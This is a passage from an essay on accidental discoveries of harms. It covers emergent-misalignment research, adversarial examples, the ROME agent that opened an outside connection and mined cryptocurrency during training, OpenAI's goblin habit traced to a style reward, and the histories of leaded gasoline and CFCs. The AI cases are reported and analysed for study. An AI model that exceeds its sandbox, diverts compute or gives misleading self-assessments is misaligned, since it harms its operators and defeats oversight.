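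These experiments fine-tuned models on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to Anthropic's setup by training GPT-4.1 on false answers that it had written itself. With the inoculation instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless variations on the instruction no longer caused any misalignment. Inoculation may therefore work better in Anthropic's setting than most of these results suggest, but a lack of misaligned answers to the usual questions is not enough to show that it has worked.

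### Asking the model whether it is misaligned

Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models' ratings of themselves could serve as a routine check for misalignment, since the original clue was a model's low rating of itself. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code to make them misaligned, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully misaligned, the models rated themselves at 0.04 on average before this training, 0.53 when misaligned and 0.19 after retraining. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-rating and harmful behaviour was 0.79.

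The ratings were least reliable after retraining, when a developer would most want to know whether the repair had worked. The two smaller models then rated themselves as much less harmful but still gave many harmful answers. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also found misaligned models whose self-descriptions did not match their behaviour, which it calls "inverted-persona" models. If Betley's model had been one of these, it might have given a reassuring answer to his question about human values.

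## Three more cases: altered images, a cryptocurrency-mining agent and a chatbot's goblins

Betley's team announced emergent misalignment less than five months after the conference deadline for its paper on self-knowledge. Christian Szegedy of Google took much longer to publish a failure he had found in image classifiers. In an interview published by Scale AI, he says he discovered in 2011 that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, and then kept the altered pictures in his drawer for "more than a year, or almost two years".

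The changes can be too small for a person to see. In an example from Communications of the ACM, a network classified a bright yellow school bus as an ostrich after subtle changes to pixels across the whole image. Szegedy and his co-authors called such pictures adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, the co-author who coined the term, later preferred a wider definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that includes any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the alteration is visible.

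### What Szegedy was trying to do

The best account of Szegedy's aim is second-hand. It comes from *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), Aman Chadha's notes on *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a lecture Goodfellow gave at Stanford on 30 May 2017. According to the notes, Szegedy had a network that classified images well, and he wanted to understand how it worked so that he could improve it. He took a picture of one object and adjusted it step by step until the network identified it as a different object.

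The network changed its answer while the picture looked almost the same, though he might have expected the picture to take on some features of the second object. According to Chadha's notes, anyone who tried this would at first suspect a bug.

Training normally adjusts a network's weights, but Szegedy held the weights fixed and adjusted the image's pixels to raise the score of a wrong label. Rumbelow and Watkins later adapted a closely related method to text.

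The episode must have happened by 2012, because Goodfellow has an email about Szegedy's work that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sent that year. Chadha's notes are therefore wrong to date it to 2013. The email is the earliest written record Goodfellow has, and it is consistent with Szegedy's date of 2011 but doesn't confirm it.

If the notes are right about Szegedy's aim, this was an accidental discovery in the strict sense. He was studying how a network recognises objects when he found how easily it fails to recognise them. The failure was closely related to his question, though. He was deliberately trying to change the network's answer, so he must have expected to succeed at some point, but it was a surprise that such a small change to the picture was enough.

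### How small changes add up

Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, explains the effect with a classifier that has only ten inputs. It is linear, which means that it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score *s*. It then converts the score into the probability that the input belongs to class 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and the classifier chooses class 1 if the score is higher than that.

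| Input | Weight | Original value | Adds to score | Altered value | Adds to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2nd | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5th | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6th | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 7th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8th | 1 | −4 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 9th | −1 | 5 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
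| 10th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total score | | | −3 | | 2 |

The original input scores −3, so the classifier gives class 1 a probability of about 5%. Karpathy then changes each number in the input by 0.5, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.5 to the score, and together they add 5, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

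A change of 0.5 is large compared with inputs like these, but the changes can be much smaller when there are more of them. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out, if each of *n* inputs changes by ε in the most damaging direction, and the average size of the weights is *m*, the score changes by

ε × *m* × *n*

A 64-by-64-pixel colour picture consists of 12,288 numbers. If the weights were the same size as in Karpathy's example, changing each number by about 0.0004 would be enough to add 5 to the score.

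Random changes of that size would have almost no effect, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. Their combined effect would typically be 0.0004 × √12,288, or less than 0.05. A tester could therefore add random noise to thousands of pictures without finding the failure. Testing on held-out pictures wouldn't find it either, because they usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and nobody has adjusted their pixels to suit a particular network's weights.

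Engineers build modern networks largely from linear parts because these make training easier, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Researchers had first blamed adversarial examples on extreme nonlinearity or on overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. But the same altered picture often fools two networks trained on different pictures, whereas overfitting should lead them to make different mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same small changes push their scores in similar directions.

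To test this explanation, they devised a method that treats a network as linear. It calculates whether raising each pixel slightly would increase or decrease the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the error. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, a single step changed the label of a picture, even though no pixel changed by more than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

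They also tried the method on handwritten digits, using a larger change, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read such digits easily, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A simple linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s got 1.6% of the original images wrong and 99% of the altered ones, so the weakness doesn't require a deep or highly nonlinear network. This is strong evidence against the earlier explanation, although it doesn't prove that linearity is the only cause in large networks.

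Older image classifiers probably had the same weakness. Karpathy trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It labeled only about 3% of images correctly, and he could make it give a picture almost any label he chose by adding a faint pattern.

### Two years from noticing to publishing

Szegedy told Scale AI that he and his manager had planned a paper on his finding, called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", a year before he eventually published one, but that he "was too lazy to do it". His colleague Wojciech Zaremba then suggested combining the result with other people's findings. Several of them withdrew their parts because they didn't think the work was interesting enough, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy and six co-authors released it on 21 December 2013 as *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

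By then, Battista Biggio and colleagues, who came to the subject from computer security, had already published a similar kind of attack earlier in 2013. Publication dates would give Biggio's team priority, but Szegedy made his discovery about two years before it was published. Goodfellow describes the two discoveries as concurrent.

Laziness may be only part of the reason for the delay. Goodfellow recalls that most researchers took little interest in such errors before about 2013, because image classifiers made so many ordinary ones. Once classifiers began to match people on some standard tests, a confident and absurd mistake was much more surprising.

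Szegedy's delay also differed from Bell's with her pulsar. He had noticed the anomaly and thought it worth a paper, but it took a colleague with another plan to get it published. In Yaqub's terms, the publication was more network-emergent than the discovery was. During the delay, some researchers heard about the result privately, as Bengio's email shows, but others had no reason to test their own classifiers for it.

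The paper later became one of the best known in its field. It was runner-up for the first test-of-time award at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*.

### Attempts to repair image classifiers

The obvious repair is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. Szegedy's team had tried this, but its method for finding the examples was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues had a faster method, so they could produce new examples throughout training. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

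They also had to change how they measured progress. At one stage the error rate on ordinary held-out digits stopped improving while the error rate on altered ones was still changing, so they used the second rate to decide when to stop training. As with grokking, the network was still learning after the usual error curve had gone flat.

The problem was still unsolved in 2018. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow attributes this mainly to who moves first. If attackers choose their attack first, developers can train a network on it and will usually win. But developers normally have to release a network first, and attackers can then look for whatever its training left out. Some defences appeared to work only because they hid the information that attackers use to calculate their changes, and pictures designed to fool a different network still got past them.

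The strongest defences also made networks worse at classifying ordinary pictures. In one comparison on ImageNet, a defended network was the better choice only if adversarial examples made up more than about 7.1% of the pictures it received. Many users of image classifiers would expect far fewer.

### The ROME agent

A firewall revealed the next failure. By 2025, a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training ROME, a language model designed to work as an agent. An agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by running a command on a computer, reading the result and deciding what to try next. The technical report, *Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025), mostly describes the software the team built to train such models. ROME solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real programming faults, more than other models of its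 size.

In each episode of reinforcement learning, ROME worked on a task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other computers. An agent that completed its task and also did something unauthorised could get the same score as one that only completed the task, so a graph of the scores would not necessarily show the unauthorised behaviour.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of serious security violations by the training servers. They included attempts to reach other parts of the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money.

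The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or by an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They could see in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

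The agent was not asked to take these actions, and none of its tasks required them. In the case that struck the researchers most, it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the controls on incoming traffic. It also mined cryptocurrency on processors reserved for training, which made the training more expensive and exposed the company to legal trouble.

The anomaly kept recurring, so the team did not dismiss it, much as Agre did not dismiss his protein when it kept appearing. After a single burst of alerts, the researchers might have corrected a firewall rule and gone back to work. Without their detailed records of every episode, they would have known which servers were involved but not that the model was the cause.

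### What the ROME evidence supports

The matching times and the logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence about why. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, which would mean that it was a means to some other end. Extra computing power could be useful for many purposes, but it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help an agent repair a program. The model might instead have imitated something in the text or recorded sessions it had learned from. The team could have tested these explanations by giving the same tasks to versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, but its account of the incident includes no such comparison. The account also doesn't give the number of episodes or the amount of computing power the agent diverted.

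The technical report covers the incident in only a few paragraphs, in a section about training data, and the abstract doesn't mention it. Axios brought it to a wider public in March 2026 with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, a headline that overstates the evidence. The agent made connections it was not supposed to make, but nothing in the team's account suggests that the model copied itself elsewhere or escaped the company's control. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's questions, so almost all the public evidence comes from the people who trained the model.

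After the incident, the team tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training, as Axios also reported. The researchers went back through their logs and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of rules or boundaries, and conduct that was deceptive or hard to audit. They then built tasks with hidden temptations to test for these failures. In one, the agent has to edit some code and could take a shortcut by altering protected system files. They also produced examples of safe behaviour on such tasks for use in later training.

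ROME only partly fits the definition of an accidental discovery. The team was studying how to train a capable agent, and it first learned of the problem from a firewall that had nothing to do with the training. But the firewall was there to catch unauthorised traffic from any source, so nobody was surprised that it detected mining. The accidental finding was that a model was doing the mining, and the team reached that conclusion through a deliberate investigation.

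### OpenAI's goblins

The first clue to a much milder failure came after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when some ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check.

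ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, and a single "little goblin" could be charming. OpenAI didn't consider the numbers especially alarming at the time.

The company usually finds faults in a model when a test score drops or a training measurement jumps, but the goblin habit caused neither. An answer that mentioned a goblin could be just as correct and useful as one that did not, and only someone who read many answers would notice the habit. A check for overfamiliarity probably would not have included "goblin" if the researcher had not asked for it.

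This makes the discovery a borderline case. The complaints were about something else, and the researcher had apparently noticed the creatures by chance. But once "goblin" was on the list, counting it was a directed test. OpenAI was also investigating what was wrong with the way its model spoke, and a strange choice of words is closely related to that question. A firewall alert is much less related to the question of how to train a coding agent.

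### Tracing the goblins to a reward

A few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed an even larger increase in GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again. This time it found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

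The personality's instructions could explain a playful tone, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

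That figure counts datasets, so it shows how widespread the preference was but not how strong. Even a weak preference can matter, because training applies a reward repeatedly. Suppose two answers explain a software fault equally well, but one calls the fault a little goblin. If that answer regularly gets a slightly higher score, the model will learn to mention goblins, even though nobody decided that it should.

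The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but goblins also appeared in other answers. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training. As goblins became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. Research on emergent misalignment had already shown that narrow training can have broad effects, and in this case the narrow training was a reward for style.

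OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers made this worse. Developers often select some of a model's answers and use them as examples for further fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers mention goblins more than usual, the examples will too, and a model trained on them will mention goblins even more. The company found many references to goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

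The evidence for the reward's role is convincing because the reward, the personality and the word are all linked. The evidence for how the habit spread is less complete. Two rates that rise together could have a common cause elsewhere in the training, and an equal proportional increase can be tiny in absolute terms if the word was rare to begin with. A stronger test would train the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, and compare the answers other users get. OpenAI doesn't describe such an experiment, and it claims only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

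OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them and published a command for users who wanted them back. OpenAI also came out of the investigation with new tools for auditing a model's behaviour.

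## Chlorofluorocarbons and lead: harms found by scientists with other questions

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed leaded gasoline in 1921 and the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant in 1928. CFCs were also used in spray cans. Both products passed safety tests, but governments later had to ban them. Clair Patterson discovered how far the lead had spread while trying to date the Earth, and James Lovelock detected CFCs in the open air while investigating summer haze.

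### How doctors tested leaded gasoline

Lead was already known to be poisonous. By 1934, according to *Round and Round It Goes*, nine countries and Queensland in Australia had banned or restricted leaded paint. Tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive that stops engines from knocking, went on sale in 1923, and within two years workers at the plants that made it had hallucinated and some had died. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the deaths at 13 to 15, while *Ethyl* counts at least 19. After one group of deaths, Time's *Tetraethyl Lead* listed three possible hazards: making the concentrated additive, handling the diluted fuel, and breathing exhaust, which concerned "the entire public".

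The makers of tetraethyl lead suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. Leake, Kolb and colleagues (1926) measured exposed people's haemoglobin, counted their red blood cells, tested their faeces for lead and looked for stippled cells, which are red blood cells speckled with dark grains. The decision to allow sales again rested on examinations of service-station workers in October 1925, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. Most of the men seemed healthy. Stippling was widespread, but the doctors did not recognise it as a warning, and they had no test for lead in blood.

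In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline if proper regulations controlled its use. It also warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that storing even a little lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It asked for the investigation to continue. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how the Public Health Service declined to pay for further investigation and left the research to the industry.

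The examinations could show whether a short period of pumping leaded gasoline made men visibly ill, but not what decades of exhaust would do to everyone else. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. By the early 1970s, Americans were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in their cars.

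### Too much lead in the zircons

Patterson's work on lead began in geology. After the Second World War he was a graduate student at the University of Chicago, where his supervisor, Harrison Brown, wanted a way to date zircons, tiny crystals found in ordinary rocks such as granite. When a zircon forms, it contains uranium but practically no lead. The uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the amounts of the two metals give the crystal's age. Another student, George Tilton, measured the uranium, while Patterson had to measure quantities of lead a thousand times smaller than anyone had studied before.

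They tried the method on a granite whose age they already knew from uranium ore that had formed at the same time. From that age and Tilton's measurements, they could calculate how much lead the zircons should contain, but Patterson kept finding more. Patterson (1995) explains in the interview *Clair C. Patterson* that he suspected one source of contamination after another, but each was harder to check than the zircon itself because measuring the lead in a chemical added more lead.

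He got round this with simultaneous equations. Suppose that a test on one gram of a chemical finds 5 units of lead and a test on two grams finds 7. If the procedure always adds *p* units and each gram of the chemical contains *r*, then

*p* + *r* = 5

*p* + 2*r* = 7

so the chemical contains 2 units per gram and the procedure adds 3. Patterson's real calculations were messier, and it took him years to find where all the lead was coming from. It was in everything he used, and even in people's hair and clothes.

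Nobody had a clean laboratory when he started. He built one because of what he had found, after Brown took him to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1952. According to OpenMind, he changed the pipes, filtered the air, sealed the room and washed the smallest utensils in acid. He also distilled the chemicals from suppliers because he didn't trust their purity.

In Yaqub's terms, the discovery was theory-led. Patterson knew what the answer should be, so he could tell his measurements were wrong, much as METR could tell its models' scores were impossible. Most people who measured lead had no such check, and Patterson says other scientists had published tens of thousands of incorrect figures for lead in ordinary things.

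### The age of the Earth

Brown had promised Patterson that dating the Earth would be "duck soup", or easy, once he could measure the lead in zircons. Patterson still needed to know the composition of the Earth's original lead. Brown believed that iron meteorites had preserved it, because they formed at about the same time as the Earth and contain almost no uranium that could have decayed into more lead.

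In *Duck Soup and Lead* (1997), Patterson recalls that the US Atomic Energy Commission turned down his proposal because it wasn't interested in the age of the Earth. Brown rewrote it in his own name and got the money. By 1953 Patterson had extracted lead from an iron meteorite in his new laboratory and flown to Chicago to measure it. Physics Today's *Getting Older* (1954) reported the resulting age as 4.5 billion years. Comparisons of uranium and lead in rocks had suggested an age of no more than 3.3 billion.

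Patterson (1956), in *Age of meteorites and the earth*, set out the full argument. Uranium-235 decays into lead-207, and uranium-238 decays more slowly into lead-206. No decay produces lead-204, so its amount stays fixed and the other two can be measured against it. Suppose that several meteorites formed at the same time from the same lead but with different amounts of uranium. If their ratios of lead-207 to lead-204 are plotted against their ratios of lead-206 to lead-204, the points should lie on a straight line, whose slope depends only on the age *T*:

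slope = (e^(λ₁*T*) − 1) / [137.8 × (e^(λ₂*T*) − 1)]

Here λ₁ is the decay rate of uranium-235 (9.72 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year), λ₂ is that of uranium-238 (1.537 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year), and 137.8 is today's ratio of uranium-238 atoms to uranium-235 atoms.

| Meteorite | Lead-206 / lead-204 | Lead-207 / lead-204 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canyon Diablo (iron) | 9.46 | 10.34 |
| Nuevo Laredo (stone) | 50.28 | 34.86 |

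The line through these two points has a slope of (34.86 − 10.34) / (50.28 − 9.46), or 0.60. The formula gives 0.59 for an age of 4.55 billion years, but only 0.41 for 4 billion. Patterson used five meteorites to calculate an age of 4.55 billion years, give or take 0.07 billion.

To show that the Earth was as old as the meteorites, he needed a sample of lead that represented the whole planet. He used sediment from the ocean floor because one sample of it probably represented more material than a dozen samples of lead ore. The lead in the sediment lay close to the meteorites' line.

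### Lead in the oceans and the snow

Patterson next wanted to study how the continents had evolved. Rivers carry lead from the land to the sea, so layers of ocean sediment preserve a record of it. Brown persuaded oil companies to pay for the research by arguing that it might help them identify deposits, although Patterson says the research had nothing to do with oil.

Some of the lead in sediment arrives in clay particles, but some was once dissolved in seawater and reached the bottom in the remains of plankton. Patterson could extract the second kind with weak acid. Since he knew how old the layers were, he could work out how much dissolved lead had passed through the oceans each year in prehistoric times. He compared this with the amount modern rivers were carrying and found that far more lead was now entering the sea. At first he wondered whether the people who had measured the rivers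 were wrong.

In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from the late 1960s, Patterson estimates that 11,000 tons of lead flowed into the northern oceans each year in prehistoric times, compared with about 430,000 tons in modern times. He attributes the increase to industry and to farming, which makes more lead dissolve out of the land. He writes that geochemists were able to "stumble on to the discovery" because they were used to handling tiny quantities of lead and knew how easily it contaminated everything.

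His own measurements of seawater supported the conclusion. Water near the surface, which is younger than the water below, contained about five times the natural amount of lead. He calculated the extra lead in all the oceans and found that cars had burned more than enough to account for it. Oil companies were funding his laboratory, and the American Petroleum Institute later withdrew its support.

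Patterson then looked for a record of lead in the air and found it in polar snow, which builds up in yearly layers. Old snow contained about a thousandth as much lead as the purest water in most laboratories, so his team wore acid-cleaned plastic suits and gloves. They cut blocks of snow at least two feet across from the walls of shafts and tunnels. In northern Greenland, lead had reached 25 times its natural level by the start of the Industrial Revolution. It rose to about 150 times over the next two centuries, then tripled in the two decades after 1940.

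The early rise shows that gasoline was not the only source, since people had been smelting lead for thousands of years. The sharp rise after 1940 fits the growth of leaded gasoline, but timing alone can't distinguish it from other industrial sources. The isotopes, the different forms of lead that Patterson had used to date meteorites, gave better evidence. Caltech's October 1965 summary, *Lead*, reports that lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen had the same isotopic composition. Prehistoric lead from the ocean floor near California had a different composition.

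Only the early discoveries were accidental. Patterson was trying to date rocks when he noticed lead contamination in his laboratory, and trying to reconstruct the history of the continents when he noticed it in the sea. By the time he dug into the snow, he was looking for lead pollution, though he says he wanted to know the natural level and measured the pollution only because it obscured that level.

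### Normal and natural

Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead, was a physician whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at its plant. He became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a laboratory that the industry paid for. Kehoe found lead in the blood of workers who didn't handle the additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics pointed out that these men worked in a contaminated plant, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too.

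Needleman objects that the villagers were a poor comparison group because they too were exposed to lead, through food that touched lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe's chemicals, instruments and laboratory air also contained lead, so his measurements started from too high a baseline. Patterson argued that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical, and that nobody knew the natural level.

Patterson had no uncontaminated people to test, so he estimated the natural level of lead in people from barium. Living things need calcium, and barium and lead enter the food chain with it. Plants and animals keep out most of the barium, so the ratio of barium to calcium is about a hundred times lower in people than in rocks. Patterson expected the ratio of lead to calcium to fall by a similar amount, but it was about the same in people as in rocks. This suggested that people contained about a hundred times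 the natural amount of lead.

The reasoning depended on an analogy between two metals and on other scientists' measurements of lead in bones, which Patterson considered unreliable. He checked the reasoning against several other metals and later against ancient skeletons. After about 25 years, he concluded that the correct figure was closer to a thousand.

Patterson published his estimates in Archives of Environmental Health in September 1965. The figures below come from Caltech's summary and his essay.

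| | Natural level (estimated) | Typical American in the 1960s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead absorbed from food, micrograms a day | 1 | 20 |
| Lead absorbed from air, micrograms a day | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Lead in blood, parts per million | Below 0.01 | 0.25 |

The average American's blood lead level was between a third and a half of the level at which doctors recognised lead poisoning, 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million. Patterson concluded that the average resident of the United States was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

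The evidence for contamination was much stronger than the evidence for illness. Patterson had no study showing that people with 0.25 parts per million of lead in their blood were worse off than people with less. He inferred harm because that level was close to the level that causes poisoning and far above the natural one. Better evidence came later from studies of children, which found effects on psychological performance at lower and lower levels.

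### Kehoe's reply and the end of leaded gasoline

Kehoe was one of the journal's reviewers for Patterson's article. He recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display his own faults, and called him "woefully ignorant" of the subject. He accepted that people had changed the face of the Earth and the mineral content of their own bodies, but thought the body could cope with the lead.

Kehoe's case rested on the claims that lead does no harm below a definite threshold, which he put at 0.8 parts per million in the blood, and that people in ordinary surroundings get rid of as much lead as they take in. Patterson replied that Kehoe had measured the lead in his volunteers' food but not in the air they breathed, and had assumed that none of the inhaled lead stayed in their bodies. He added that the absence of obvious poisoning below the threshold did not rule out milder damage.

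Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in June 1966. Kehoe said he had more experience in the field than "anyone else alive", and that there was "not the slightest" evidence that people were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. Patterson answered that city dwellers had an average of 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood and people outside cities 0.11, a difference he attributed to the air. In 1965, California's health department had produced a report with the industry that found no cause for alarm. Patterson persuaded the governor to order a review, and in 1967 the department reversed its position, using the same data.

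Patterson's campaign cost him some of his funding. According to Needleman, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to have him dismissed. When the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it left Patterson out and made Kehoe a consultant. Patterson served on a second panel, which reported in 1980, but he disagreed with the other members enough to add his own chapter to the report.

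Patterson's work was one of several reasons that leaded gasoline disappeared. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes the rule that the new US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in February 1972. In its supporting document, the agency relied on medical evidence that lead interferes with the production of heme, part of haemoglobin, particularly at blood levels above 0.4 parts per million. Car makers also needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases.

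According to OpenMind, the first required reductions in gasoline lead came in 1976, and American filling stations stopped selling leaded gasoline on 31 December 1995, a few weeks after Patterson died. Needleman reports that the average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 (about 0.15 parts per million) to 3.6 by the late 1990s. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that every country has now stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars.

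### Jensen's unidentified peaks

In 1964 Sören Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, began looking for the pesticide DDT in people and wildlife. His instrument separated the chemicals in a sample and drew a peak for each one, but some peaks matched neither DDT nor anything else he knew. He found the unknown substances in fish and in a dead white-tailed eagle, and later in hair from his own family. They were also in museum feathers from eagles that lived in 1944, before Swedish farmers used DDT widely, so they could not have formed when DDT broke down. In 1966 Jensen identified them as PCBs, oily compounds that manufacturers had been selling since 1929, mainly for electrical equipment.

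### Gases chosen because they were safe

Jensen's instrument used an electron capture detector, which Lovelock, a British chemist, had invented in 1957. The detector is extremely sensitive to chlorine compounds, including CFCs.

General Motors had wanted CFCs for its Frigidaire refrigerators. In the 1920s refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. Some could also catch fire. Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne looked for a non-toxic, non-flammable gas that boiled at a suitable temperature, and in 1928 they made dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12.

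The chemists developing CFCs tested the gas on a guinea pig, which survived, but an animal that breathed the next batch died. Four of their five bottles of antimony trifluoride, one of the ingredients, contained an impurity that produced phosgene, a poison gas. They had happened to start with the uncontaminated bottle. If they had opened another one first, they might well have given up on CFCs.

The US Bureau of Mines then had dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs breathe air containing about 20% CFC-12 for several hours a day for weeks, and found that the gas did them very little harm. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated its safety to a meeting of chemists by filling his lungs with it and blowing out a candle.

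These tests correctly showed that a leaking refrigerator was much less dangerous with CFCs than with the gases they replaced. CFCs were safer because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason they stay in the atmosphere for decades. None of the tests covered what would happen to the gas after it escaped outdoors.

### Lovelock and the summer haze

In the late 1960s Lovelock noticed that haze often spoiled the view from his holiday cottage in the west of Ireland, and he wondered whether it was natural or came from industry. To find out, he measured CFC-11, a spray-can gas with no natural source. He expected air that had passed over cities to contain more of it. The hazy air did contain more, which suggested that the haze was pollution. But clean air from the Atlantic also contained some.

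In 1971 Lovelock took his detector aboard the research ship Shackleton, which was sailing from Britain to Antarctica, to find out whether CFC-11 was everywhere. He detected it all along the route, and he and two colleagues reported the results in Nature in January 1973. The average concentration was about 50 parts per trillion. The total in the atmosphere was close to the total ever made, so little of it could have broken down.

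The paper stated that the compounds presented "no conceivable hazard" and recommended them as tracers for the movement of air and seawater. The statement was reasonable with regard to breathing, since the animals in the Bureau of Mines tests had breathed CFC-12 at about four billion times that concentration. Lovelock later called the sentence one of his greatest blunders.

Like Patterson, Lovelock found a contaminant all over the world while studying something else. Contamination had ruined Patterson's measurements, but Lovelock was pleased with it because it was useful to him. He did not discover that it was harmful.

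### Where the gases go

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements at a meeting in 1972. He wanted to know what would happen to the CFCs, and Mario Molina, a young researcher who joined him in the autumn of 1973, chose this as his project. They were studying a question in basic chemistry, and neither of them expected to find an environmental problem.

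They first considered the usual ways gases leave the lower atmosphere. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, but CFCs barely dissolve. Sunlight breaks up some gases, but CFCs do not absorb the light that reaches the ground. Many others react with hydroxyl, a short-lived combination of oxygen and hydrogen, but CFCs do not. That left CFCs to drift up into the stratosphere over decades.

There they meet ultraviolet light that the air below would have blocked. It splits off a chlorine atom, as in this reaction for CFC-11:

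CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The resulting chlorine monoxide then meets one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight produces in the stratosphere:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the last two reactions together gives

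O₃ + O → 2O₂

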